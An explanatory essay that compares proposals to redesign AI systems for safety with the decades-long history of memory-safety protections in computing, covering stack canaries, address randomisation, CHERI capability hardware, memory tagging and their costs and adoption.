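# Guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and tool AI compared with capability hardware

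## Adding protection to existing systems or rebuilding them

When engineers find that a widely used kind of system is unsafe, they can add protections to the existing system or redesign its foundations, in which case whatever others have built on them must change too. The safety measures that artificial intelligence (AI) companies use today are mostly add-on protections. A few proposals would require a redesign instead. Guaranteed safe AI would require a mathematical proof that a system meets a safety specification, Scientist AI would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own, and tool AI would leave decisions and actions to people.

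Computer designers have heard similar requests for decades, many about how programs use memory. The closest parallel to the AI proposals is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor extension. Old programs still run on it but gain no protection until someone recompiles them (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*). What does this experience suggest about the AI proposals?

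### Pointers and memory errors

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. A pointer is a stored value that gives the number, or address, of one of those cells. Programs use pointers constantly, for instance to find the text of a web page or the next item in a list. A memory error happens when a program follows a pointer to memory it is not entitled to use. The error is spatial if the pointer has run past the end of the data it belongs to, and temporal if the program has already released that memory for other uses. Memory safety is the absence of both kinds of error. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, rely on the programmer to prevent them, which *SoK*, a 2013 survey of attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes as very error-prone.

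A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into a processor's elementary operations. The full list of those operations is the processor's instruction set. If the compiler can add a protection, software makers only have to recompile their existing code. If the protection needs new instructions, somebody has to make and sell new chips first.

Memory errors matter because attackers can exploit them. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) describes the textbook case, the stack-smashing attack. When a program calls a function, it stores the return address, where execution should resume afterwards, in a region of memory called the stack, next to the function's own variables. Suppose one of these variables is a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory for a user's input, and the program doesn't check the input's length. An attacker can then send a string that runs past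 the end of the buffer and overwrites the return address with the address of machine code hidden in the same string. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to that code, and if the program has administrator's rights, the attacker gets them too. Some attacks need no code from the attacker. In one example from Szekeres and colleagues, the attacker only overwrites the variable that records whether the user is an administrator.

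Such errors account for a large share of serious security holes. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that memory errors are the root cause of about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixes and enters in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. That share had barely changed in more than a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. Chromium's *Memory safety*, from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, also reports around 70%, based on 912 high- or critical-severity bugs since 2015. Half of those memory errors were uses of memory the program had already released.

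The figure describes large products written in C and C++, and it counts bugs rather than the damage they cause. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that the share on Android fell below 20% in 2025, after Google moved much of its new code to Rust, a language that enforces memory safety. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) attribute only 92 of 1,448 catalogued vulnerabilities in seven open-source database systems to memory errors. They used a language model to classify the vulnerabilities and kept only the cases on which three runs agreed, so their count may well be low.

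### How developers make today's AI models

Developers train modern AI models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next fragment a little more probable. This repeats over trillions of fragments of books, web pages and program code. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Companies then use the model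 as an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Ordinary software passes the model's outputs to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task ends.

None of these stages produces a description of the finished model's behaviour that engineers could check the model against, as they check a bridge against its drawings. Developers learn what a model does largely by testing it. The redesign proposals are meant to address this gap, and they would discard or rework some of the training methods, scoring procedures or agent-dependent products that companies have invested in.

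### Two protections that became defaults

The stack canary is a modest protection that Cowan and colleagues added to gcc, a widely used free compiler, by changing fewer than 100 lines of its code. The modified compiler makes every function place a random value, the canary, between its variables and the return address. An overflowing string that reaches the return address has to overwrite the canary first. The program checks the value just before the function returns and halts if it has changed. Programmers did not have to alter their source code, and the protected programs still worked with old libraries (shared collections of ready-made code that most programs use).

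They tried it on eight programs with known security holes. Every attack gave the attacker control of the unprotected program, but failed in its original form once the canary was added. The protection was partly lucky in two cases, because the attacks on Perl and SuperProbe did not touch a return address. Those attacks failed only because the canaries had shifted the layout of memory, and adjusted versions succeeded.

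The same researchers also built a stronger version, MemGuard, which blocks writes to the return address while a function is active. It needs no secret value that an attacker could guess. In a test that timed gcc, the canary added 7% to the running time, whereas MemGuard tripled it in its lighter form and multiplied it by about fifty in its fuller one. But ctags, a small program that indexes source code, took 42% to 80% longer with the canary. The researchers planned to reduce the slowdown by skipping the check in functions where no overflow could start. The canary was the version that spread, and by 2013 Szekeres and colleagues put its slowdown at less than 1%.

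Address space layout randomisation, the other common add-on, works by hiding things. An attacker who wants to redirect a program has to know where in memory the useful code lies, so the operating system places the parts of each program at random addresses every time it starts. The design document of PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, states the protection as a probability. If the attacker still has to find N random bits and the layout changes after every attempt, the chance of success within x attempts is

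P = 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x.

Libraries on the 32-bit Intel processors of the time had 16 random bits, so each guess had a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, and 16,384 guesses gave a 22% chance. Some servers keep the same layout from one connection to the next, which lets the attacker rule out each wrong guess. The chance of success within x attempts is then x / 2^N for N random bits, and 65,536 attempts are certain to succeed. However, a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which warns the defender.

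All of this depends on the addresses staying secret. If a second bug lets the attacker read a single useful address, the attacker has little left to guess. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past randomisation this way.

Both protections have well-known holes, then, and both went into wide use, while much stronger ones did not. The survey's figures suggest why:

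| Protection | What it stops | Average slowdown | Works with unmodified libraries | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Overflows that reach a return address | about 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | Attacks that need a known library address | about 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Address randomisation, main program too (32-bit) | Attacks that need any known code address | 10% | Yes | No |
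| WIT (checks where each write may land) | Most corruption of data | 10% | No | No |
| SoftBound (checks every pointer's bounds) | All spatial errors | 67% | Only in part | No |
| SoftBound with CETS (also checks for released memory) | All spatial and temporal errors | 116% | Only in part | No |

The slowdowns were measured by the tools' own developers on different machines and programs, so small differences mean little, but the link between slowdown and adoption is still clear. Address randomisation shows it best because the technique stays the same and only the slowdown changes. Linux distributions switched it on where it caused no slowdown, but most left it off for the main program, where it caused a 10% slowdown. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely reach wide use, and some in the industry put the limit at 5%. Speed is not the only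 factor. WIT had a fairly low overhead but failed, according to the survey, because of poor compatibility. A protected program that loads an unmodified library can raise false alarms, and few companies will ship software that stops for no reason.

Two safeguards that AI companies use closely resemble these add-ons. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and output classifiers are separate models that check its output and block what looks dangerous.

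Protections that are easy to add can also keep an old design in use for longer. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) warned that the browser's main defences, which isolate its parts to limit the harm a hijacked one can do, were reaching their limits. Five years later, the vast majority of Chromium's code was still C++. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, as AI models took over much of the finding and patching. Google still expects protections that run alongside the old code to bring diminishing returns within a few years, and sees safer languages as the long-term answer.

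### Six questions for every case

The track record of canaries, randomisation and stronger alternatives suggests six questions to ask about any safety measure, whether it protects a chip or an AI model.

1. What does it guarantee, and on what assumptions? Randomisation offers odds. SoftBound comes with a formal proof that it detects every spatial error, but the proof helps only if every module of the program carries the checks. Assumptions also age: Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK*, a more recent survey, find that memory defences often fail once the conditions around them change.

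2. What must people replace? The answer may be a compiler setting, the source code, the chip or, for AI, the way developers train a model. Szekeres and colleagues report that most industry experts consider it impractical even to annotate existing source code. New hardware is not always an obstacle. Processors gained the ability to mark memory as data that they must never execute, and the protection became standard because it cost almost nothing to run and most programs could ignore it.

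3. What does it cost to run? For a program the cost is time and memory. For an AI system it also includes any loss in the quality or range of what the system can do. The choice of test matters a good deal, since a protection looks cheap on software that spends most of its time waiting for a disk or a network.

4. Does existing work still run? PointGuard, a scheme that encrypted every pointer in memory, had a weak key, but the survey gives a different main reason for its failure: it worked with neither existing source code nor existing compiled programs.

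5. Does the first adopter gain if nobody else follows? With canaries the answer is mostly yes, because one recompiled program is safer even on a machine full of unprotected ones. There are exceptions. One of the eight programs in the StackGuard tests, umount, stayed vulnerable after recompilation because the faulty code was in a shared library, and the attack stopped only when the researchers recompiled the library as well.

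6. Who pays? A few compiler engineers did the work for canaries, and application programmers did almost none. Other measures put the bill on every software maker, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues argue that the engineering effort of integration often decides adoption. The party that pays may also differ from the party that benefits. An AI developer that rebuilt its systems for safety would bear the expense and the delay itself, while much of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers.

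## How CHERI works and what it costs

On an ordinary processor, a program can try to use any number it computes as a memory address, and attackers exploit this. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International started CHERI in 2010 to change this, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. On a CHERI processor, programs access memory through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each specify a region of memory and how the program may use it.

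### Inside a capability

On a 64-bit processor a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer, plus one extra bit that programs cannot address. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, describe its parts:

- The address is the same 64-bit number that an ordinary pointer would hold.
- The bounds are the limits of the region that the program may reach through this capability. Two full addresses would need another 128 bits, and early capabilities were indeed 256 bits long, as Edge reports. Later versions compress the bounds much as scientific notation shortens a large number, so they become less exact as the region grows. The memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to a program, therefore has to align and pad large objects. Otherwise the bounds of one object could cover part of its neighbour.
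- The permissions state whether the program may read the region, write to it or execute code from it, and whether it may load or store other capabilities there.
- The validity tag is the extra bit, which shows that the capability is genuine. If a program overwrites any part of a stored capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the capability no longer works.

CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* describes two rules for how programs get capabilities. Provenance validity means that a program can only use a capability derived from another valid one through permitted steps. Monotonicity means that the new capability can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from. When the machine starts, its firmware holds capabilities to all of memory. The operating system derives smaller ones from these for each program, and the program's allocator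 derives still smaller ones for each object.

Unlike address randomisation, CHERI does not rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or leak. Researchers have also produced computer-checked proofs that the instruction set of Morello, Arm's CHERI prototype, enforces key properties such as the correct comparison of bounds. The proofs cover only the instruction set, so software that sets the wrong bounds can still undo the protection.

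### One write past the end of a buffer

The University of Cambridge's *Exercise an inter-stack-object buffer overflow* is a short C program with two 16-byte buffers, `lower` and `upper`, side by side. The program writes "a" to the first byte of `upper`, then writes "b" to position 16 of `lower`. Positions count from 0, so `lower` ends at position 15, and position 16 is the first byte of `upper`.

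An ordinary processor takes the address of `lower`, adds 16 and stores the "b" there. The program continues with a corrupted `upper` and no sign of an error. Reading position 16 instead would have returned a byte from `upper`.

The CHERI compiler adds an instruction that limits the pointer to the 16 bytes of `lower`. The program can still add 16 to this pointer, but when it tries to write, the processor checks the address against the bounds. The address is just past the end, so the processor raises an exception, as the University of Cambridge's *Answers* show. A read at position 16 would fail in the same way. The function that does the writing has four instructions in both versions because CHERI's store instruction does the check itself.

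Software determines how tight the bounds are. In another of the University of Cambridge's *Answers*, a buffer and a number belong to the same 132-byte structure, and an overflow from the buffer into the number still succeeds on CHERI. By default, the compiler gives the pointer the bounds of the whole structure because some C code uses a pointer to one part of a structure to reach the rest. Programmers can ask for tighter bounds, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from them in small tests.

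### Old programs and compartments

In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those that programmers never see, such as return addresses. Hybrid code uses capabilities only for the pointers that a programmer has marked. Developers who convert an ordinary program to pure-capability code have to recompile it and every library it links to, because capabilities are larger than ordinary pointers and change the layout of data in memory.

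A program not recompiled for CHERI still uses plain numbers as addresses. The processor checks them against one default capability, which covers all the memory the program may use, so a write that runs from one buffer into the next passes the check. Old programs therefore run on CHERI but gain no protection from their own memory errors. The operating system can still narrow the default capability to isolate a whole program from the rest of the system, as Microsoft explains in *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022).

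Capabilities can also divide a single program into compartments. A compartment is all the memory that a piece of code can reach from the capabilities it holds, including through any further capabilities stored in that memory. Browsers already isolate risky code in separate processes, but each process adds substantial overhead, and even successful designs typically have only a handful of compartments. With CHERI, creating a compartment can take as little work as requesting memory. An attacker who took over a library in its own compartment could reach only what that library can reach.

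The hard part is the programming, because C gives programmers no tools for noticing when they give another compartment access. For example, when trusted code adds an item to a list that belongs to another compartment, that compartment gets a pointer to the item and access to everything reachable from it.

### Freed memory

Bounds do not help when a program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it. If the allocator gives the same memory to a new object, the old pointer is still a valid capability and now reaches the new object. CHERI systems deal with this through revocation, which is done mostly in software. The allocator puts freed memory in quarantine instead of reusing it immediately. A periodic sweep of the program's memory disables every capability that points into the quarantine, and the allocator reuses the space only after that sweep. The sweep is possible because the tags show exactly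 which parts of memory hold pointers.

A simple sweep would freeze the program for several seconds at a time, according to Microsoft. Newer versions skip the parts of memory that hold no capabilities and do most of the sweeping while the program runs. *CHERI-D* (2026) compares three schemes by running standard benchmark programs on a prototype processor. Cornucopia Reloaded, the basis of revocation in CheriBSD (a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI), slowed the programs by 13.3% on average, the newer PICASSO by 5.8% and CHERI-D itself by 1.6%. *PICASSO* (2026) reports similar slowdowns of 11% for Cornucopia Reloaded and 5% for PICASSO. Both newer schemes need further changes to the processor, and both were slower than Cornucopia Reloaded on one benchmark, xalancbmk.

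Revocation does not cover the stack, where functions create and discard variables too quickly for a quarantine. CheriBSD also does not use revocation inside its kernel (the core of the operating system). *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says it is unclear whether a practical version for kernels is possible.

### How many vulnerabilities it stops

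*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft received in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. Microsoft later estimated the share at about 43% of the vulnerabilities it received that year, rising to almost 70% if revocation also protected the heap, the memory that programs request while running. The 43% appears to be a share of all vulnerabilities, not just memory-safety ones. If so, the two estimates roughly agree, because memory errors make up about 70% of Microsoft's total, and two thirds of 70% is 47%.

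In 2021, CHERI's own developers estimated that it would probably have stopped 91% of past vulnerabilities in the X11 window system and 82% in the Qt toolkit, but only 43% in the KDE desktop.

Kernels are harder to protect. Li and colleagues at the University of Utah classified 439 vulnerabilities in Linux and FreeBSD, with at least two people checking each one. CHERI would block 61% of them with revocation and 35% without it, and the lower figure is the relevant one for CheriBSD's kernel today. For a subset of vulnerabilities in device drivers, they estimated that CHERI with revocation would block 70% and a rewrite in Rust would block 84%.

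Many of the remaining vulnerabilities involve no bad pointer. In one FreeBSD case, the kernel lacked a permission check, so a process inside a jail (a confined environment) could change the root directory outside it. Every memory access in such an attack is legitimate, so CHERI allows it. CHERI also does not stop a program from reading memory that still holds old data, or from using a pointer to one type of object as if it pointed to another. Li and colleagues count releasing the same memory twice as unprotected, while Meignan--Masson and colleagues caught it in their tests, probably because the outcome depends on the allocator. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its scope, and Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, defeated its protections in an emulator with one or two precisely targeted hardware faults.

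### What it costs in speed and memory

Most speed measurements come from Morello, which Arm made by adding CHERI to an existing server processor. Meignan--Masson and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tried to port six databases to it and compared the results with ordinary versions on the same board. They summarise the slowdown as 20–60%, but their results for individual databases look rather different:

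| Database | Lines of code | Lines added / removed | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 / 33 | 5% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 / 9 | 53% in memory, 48% with data on disk |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 / 3 | None measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 / 10 | Negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Not given | Port handled only simple queries |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | Not given | Not ported |

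Only LevelDB falls within the headline range. It keeps recent data in small items joined by pointers. CHERI doubles the size of each pointer, so fewer fit in the cache, the small, fast memory close to the processor. SQLite mostly links its data through integers, which stay the same size. Redis also uses many pointers, but it handles relatively few operations per second, so the extra work per operation matters less. Memory use rose by up to 66% in Redis and LevelDB, which use many pointers, and hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB.

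Tests of single data structures showed much larger slowdowns than tests of whole databases, which also spend time on other tasks, such as interpreting queries. Insertions into one kind of search tree took 200% longer, and a queue shared between threads took up to 858% longer. The study's figures don't include the time needed to protect released memory, because Morello's version of Linux has no revocation.

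Part of the slowdown comes from the prototype, Morello. Arm had about a year to develop it and started from a processor designed for 64-bit pointers. Watson and colleagues report a slowdown of 5.7% on a set of standard benchmarks, after engineers had retuned the design and worked around a flaw in the way it predicts bounds. They estimate 1.8% to 3% for a mature processor, based on running ordinary code with pointers enlarged to 128 bits, which measures the slowdown from bigger pointers without Morello's other weaknesses. Neither figure includes revocation. The prototype's slowdown is just above the stricter 5% limit for wide adoption, and the estimate for a mature processor is below it.

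Software can also cause slowdowns. In *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter*, Lowther, Jacob and Singer (2023) moved MicroPython, a small version of Python, to Morello and found it ran five times slower on average. MicroPython allocates memory in blocks whose size depends on integer size. With larger pointers, objects no longer fitted into single blocks, and the search for free space became extremely slow. After the researchers corrected this and a similar assumption, and patched some inefficient compiler output by hand, MicroPython was still 1.7 times slower than the ordinary version.

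Codasip, a processor company, designed its X730 core with CHERI from the start and can build almost the same core without it, called the A730, which allows a cleaner comparison. According to the company's talk, which Edge reports, CHERI reduces speed by less than 5% and increases silicon area by less than 5%, and both cores reach the same maximum frequency. These are Codasip's own figures, but they are close to the Morello results.

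CHERI seems to add proportionally far more area to a very small core. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) gives figures for Ibex, a core for simple devices from the open-source chip developer lowRISC. Adding CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for such devices, increases Ibex from 57,000 to 90,000 gates (the basic units of a digital circuit). That is an increase of about 58%, though the extra 33,000 gates would be a tiny fraction of a server processor. Ibex with conventional memory protection already needs 81,000 gates, so CHERIoT adds only about 11% for a maker who would otherwise include that protection.

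### Moving software to CHERI

In the 2021 desktop study, CHERI's developers adapted about six million lines of C and C++, including much of KDE, in three staff months, changing only 0.026% of the lines. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines, and Lowther and colleagues cite a study in which some memory allocators needed up to 10%. Kernels and allocators need more changes because they take pointers apart and build new ones, which most applications don't do. A common problem is code that stores a pointer in an integer variable and later converts it back, because the integer has room for the address but not for the bounds and permissions.

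CHERI can also break working code. Redis relies on the words of its start-up command being adjacent in memory, and it writes across all of them through a pointer to the first. On CHERI, that pointer covers only the first word, so the Munich researchers had to restrict what Redis writes. They could not port MySQL because it depends on the encryption library OpenSSL, which had no pure-capability version.

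*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the fullest account of these difficulties. It analyses the reports of 15 teams from industry and universities that spent up to 12 months porting software relevant to defence to Morello. The code changes were often small. One team needed ten lines of build settings and 39 changed lines for a library of 216,650 lines. But finding which lines to change could take a long time, and many teams had to reduce the scope of their projects.

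Faily groups the obstacles into six kinds: missing dependencies, scarce knowledge, missing tools, slower performance, an unstable platform and old assumptions in the code. For example, the build tool CMake uses pointer size to determine whether a machine is 32-bit or 64-bit, and 128-bit pointers broke this test. Teams also struggled with outdated instructions, unreliable debuggers and operating system crashes. At times, one popular communication framework handled 35% less traffic, although the cause could have been the hardware, the compiler or mistakes in the port. Some of these problems came from the experimental board, but others, such as the dependence on open-source projects with different priorities, would remain on a finished product.

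The teams also found that the CHERI tools exposed memory bugs other tools had missed, and one team saw reason to test code on Morello even if it would later run on ordinary processors. But the teams did little to test security, so the study is better evidence about the effort of using CHERI than about the protection it provides.

CHERI normally stops a program when it catches an error, and Faily warns that stopping could be a safety hazard in some systems. Some default compiler settings weaken the protection so that more existing code keeps working. Faily recommends removing those defaults, even though this would make porting more expensive.

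## CHERI's route to market and the memory tagging that shipped first

CHERI began as a DARPA-funded research project in 2010, and for most of the next decade companies could not buy a chip that used it. The British government made the first big push towards a product when it announced the Digital Security by Design programme in January 2019. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), explains what the programme set out to fix and how far it had got after five years.

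### Chip makers, software makers and buyers

Engineers have known about weaknesses in hardware security since the 1970s, and DSIT blames the lack of progress on a market in which each group waits for another. Chip makers will not produce a processor that has no software, because it would have no customers, and software makers will not write code for a processor that does not exist. Buyers could end the wait by asking for safer products, but most don't know about the risk. The companies have good reason to wait, because one that moved first would spend a lot of money and might well get nothing back.

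The programme therefore paid for hardware and software at the same time. Arm built the Morello prototype, and universities and companies received grants to write software for it. Seven further projects tested CHERI in particular industries, including cars, online shopping and the gas network. The funding was due to run from 2020 to 2024, but the government later extended it to 2025. Google and Microsoft also contributed, and private investment was ahead of its £50 million target for 2023.

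By the spring of 2024, an estimated 875 people in 136 companies had worked with CHERI, which is a small community. The scheme for distributing Morello boards had given out nearly 40, mostly to small firms. The large companies whose choices could shift the market had taken less interest in the scheme because the incentives were too small to matter to them. Most of the people who knew about CHERI were engineers and security specialists, and the senior managers who decide what a company builds had often never heard of it. DSIT also found that the funded projects had shown that the technology works but had been less successful at demonstrating its commercial benefits.

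Morello was never likely to become a product itself. A board cost around $10,000, and DSIT expected a commercial version to need significant demand to cover its development costs. Programmers now had a chip to experiment with but were still waiting for one that could go into a product.

### Small devices first

DSIT looked at five markets and expected very different things from them:

| Market | Forecast in 2024 | Main reasons |
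|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Unlikely in the near term | CHERI competes for chip area with features that buyers want more, and a large body of software would need updating |
| Embedded and internet-connected devices | Most likely to come first | Processors are simpler and cheaper, and many products have little old code |
| Telecoms infrastructure | Strong benefits, slow uptake | Equipment is expensive, and operators need a return on it before they replace it |
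| Defence | Possible, through government purchasing | The sector is interested, but secrecy makes it harder to share results |
| Cars | Some likelihood | Development cycles are long, and supply chains and regulation are complex |

Phones were the largest market for chips, with $104 billion of the $534 billion spent in 2022, but the least promising one for CHERI. DSIT thought a company like Google or Apple would need many thousands of engineering hours, perhaps millions, to recompile its software for CHERI and make good use of it. The maker of a new sensor or industrial controller may have no old code to recompile.

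Companies had already begun to move in that direction. Microsoft, which took part in the British programme, led the work on CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for small devices. CHERIoT builds on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company can use without a licence fee. The chip developer lowRISC offered a CHERIoT-style test board, Sonata, for £300 to £400. Codasip wanted to be first to market with memory-safe processors, so it developed its CHERI core without a grant from the programme. But Codasip sells designs, so a customer still has to turn the core into a chip.

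SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up founded in 2022, is trying to sell CHERI chips. Its ICENI range uses the CHERIoT version of lowRISC's Ibex core. When version 1.0 of the CHERIoT instruction set came out in November 2025, CHERIoT (2025) reported that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory and that SCI would scale up to mass production in 2026. By September 2026, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026), the company had raised £5 million in new investment, taken orders worth more than £2 million, won government contracts worth £7.7 million, and agreed partnerships with Google Research and Microsoft. The orders were tiny by the chip industry's standards, and the government contracts were worth nearly four times as much, although SCI's chief executive, Haydn Povey, called demand "overwhelming". In November 2026, a short promotional article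 by Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, still described the company as developing the ICENI range.

*CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), from the industry group CHERI Alliance, is similarly sober. It reports that adoption is growing but consists mostly of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software is maturing quickly, but hardware is progressing more slowly, and most organisations still work with development boards, early microcontrollers or reprogrammable chips that imitate a CHERI processor. The obstacles it lists include a shortage of production chips, fragmented programming tools, too few trained people and limited commercial demand. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, so it has little reason to exaggerate any of these.

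Public money seems to have solved about half of the waiting problem. Programmers got a machine to work on, and CheriBSD now has more than 10,000 packages that make full use of CHERI. Chip makers have moved more slowly. In March 2026 lowRISC (2026) released CHERI-Mocha, an open design for a CHERI system that can run Linux, and asked for partners willing to take it to silicon production. The British government is funding the work until 2028.

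### The late RISC-V standard

A shared standard would make it less risky for a chip maker to adopt CHERI first. Software written for one company's CHERI chip would run on another's, and the chip maker would not have to worry that the design might change after its chips went into production. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, planned in its *CHERI Ratification Plan* to freeze the CHERI specification in June 2025 and have its board ratify it on 28 August 2025.

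Neither happened on time. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* records that in October 2025 reviewers were still working with the CHERI group on how to organise and name the parts of the extension. By May 2026 the draft had reached the "stable" stage. *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, also from RISC-V International, lists three later stages: the freeze, a check that the text is ready for ratification, and final approval by the board. In late June 2026, ten months after the planned date, CHERI was still missing from *Ratified ISA Extensions*, the organisation's official list.

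The size of the change probably explains some of the delay. Most RISC-V extensions add instructions to an existing base architecture. *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation* (Kurd, 2025) explains that CHERI doubles the width of every register that can hold an address, so its designers had to define new base architectures. The draft was already 278 pages long in April 2025. Smaller protections were ratified more easily. RISC-V International ratified shadow stacks, which keep a protected second copy of each return address, in June 2024. They do not yet work with CHERI, which will need a separate version.

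The delay has not stopped SCI, which builds to CHERIoT's own specification. CHERIoT's developers hope that the RISC-V standard will become a core shared by all the CHERI variants. Until RISC-V International ratifies it, anyone who makes a CHERI chip risks the chip not matching the final standard.

### How memory tagging works

Meanwhile, a cheaper hardware protection reached the market before CHERI. Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019, at first as a tool for finding bugs. The processor keeps a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each 16-byte chunk of memory. Each pointer also carries a tag, stored in some of the upper bits that the address does not need. Whenever a program follows a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and blocks the access if they differ.

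Suppose an allocator hands out two neighbouring 16-byte buffers, tagged 5 and 9, and a program writes one byte past the end of the first. The pointer has tag 5 but the memory it reaches has tag 9, so the processor stops the write. The allocator can ensure that this kind of error is caught by never giving neighbours the same tag. It also changes the tag when it reuses freed memory, so an old pointer normally no longer matches. CHERI needs a quarantine and a sweep through memory to stop old pointers from reaching reused memory.

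The weakness is the small number of tags. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, so a wrong access to memory with a random tag slips through about once in 16 tries, or 6.25% of the time. The formula for address randomisation applies here too, with N = 4. If the tags change after every attempt, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of success within 11 attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − 2^−4)^11 ≈ 51%.

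An attacker's 1 in 16 chance of guessing a tag is much higher than the 1 in 65,536 chance against randomised libraries, but the processor checks tags on every access to tagged memory. An exploit that needs two independent wrong accesses therefore gets through only once in 256 tries, and each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record. Unlike CHERI, memory tagging also depends on keeping its tags secret. A tagged pointer is still an ordinary number, so an attacker who learns the tag of a piece of memory can build a pointer that matches it.

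Tagging misses some errors altogether. A 20-byte object takes up two chunks, or 32 bytes, and a write into the 12 spare bytes goes undetected. An overflow from one field of an object into the next also goes undetected, and CHERI allows it too under its default settings.

In return, existing software needs very little change to use tagging. Pointers stay 64 bits long, data keeps its layout, and the allocator can handle nearly all of the tagging for memory that a program requests while running. The tags take up 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or one thirty-second of the total. Peter (2026), who works on running Linux on Apple's computers, found that Apple's M5 chip sets aside exactly this share at the end of ordinary memory, which is half a gigabyte on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

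Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested tagging on the same kinds of database software as CHERI and found a slowdown of about 10%, compared with their headline range of 20–60% for CHERI. About 10% is the most that the industry has usually accepted. Checks done purely in software slowed LevelDB lookups by as much as 79%. The comparison with CHERI slightly favours tagging, because the researchers measured tagging on a commercial Ampere server and CHERI on the Morello prototype, whose weaknesses account for part of the slowdown. But a company choosing today faces the same imbalance, since it can buy servers with tagging but not with CHERI.

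### Apple's deployment

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement on every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is on by default and covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Google had earlier offered memory tagging on Android, but only as an opt-in feature for users at particular risk.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes five years of work. The company started from Arm's 2019 design and judged it too weak to use against attackers. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The design also didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could reach that memory by overflowing a tagged buffer. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022, and then designed its chips and operating system around it.

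Much of the effort went into keeping the tags secret. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but an attacker can use the small timing differences that remain to work out a tag. Researchers had already defeated tagging on Google's Pixel phones this way. Apple says tags cannot influence this early execution on its chips.

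Apple also reduced the overhead of tagging by using tags only where it needed them. Its allocators already keep different types of data on separate pages of memory, which stops many attacks without tags. The tags protect the smaller objects that share a page with others of the same type. Apple claims the effect on performance is minimal but gives no figure.

DSIT's forecast about phones looks right so far, since no phone maker has announced a CHERI device, but its reasoning needs correcting. DSIT doubted that phone makers had much reason to give up chip area for security, yet Apple gave up area, speed and memory to add tagging. Apple also didn't have to wait for other companies, because it designs the processor, the operating system and the main programming tools itself. Apple did avoid creating work for outside developers. Their apps keep running as before, and they can turn on the new protection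 if they want it. With CHERI, thousands of them would have had to recompile their apps first.

### The first year of attacks

Apple's own attack team worked against the design from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild six sets of exploits that attackers had used against iPhones, but could not get any of them to work on the new system, even with new bugs swapped in. In the first public test by outsiders, in spring 2026, the attackers succeeded.

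Calif, a security research company, found two bugs in the kernel of macOS, which has the same protection on computers with the M5 chip. It found them on 25 April and had a working exploit on 1 May. The exploit gives an ordinary user account full control of the machine by corrupting the kernel's data, without needing to hijack its code. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past Apple's protection still took human experts.

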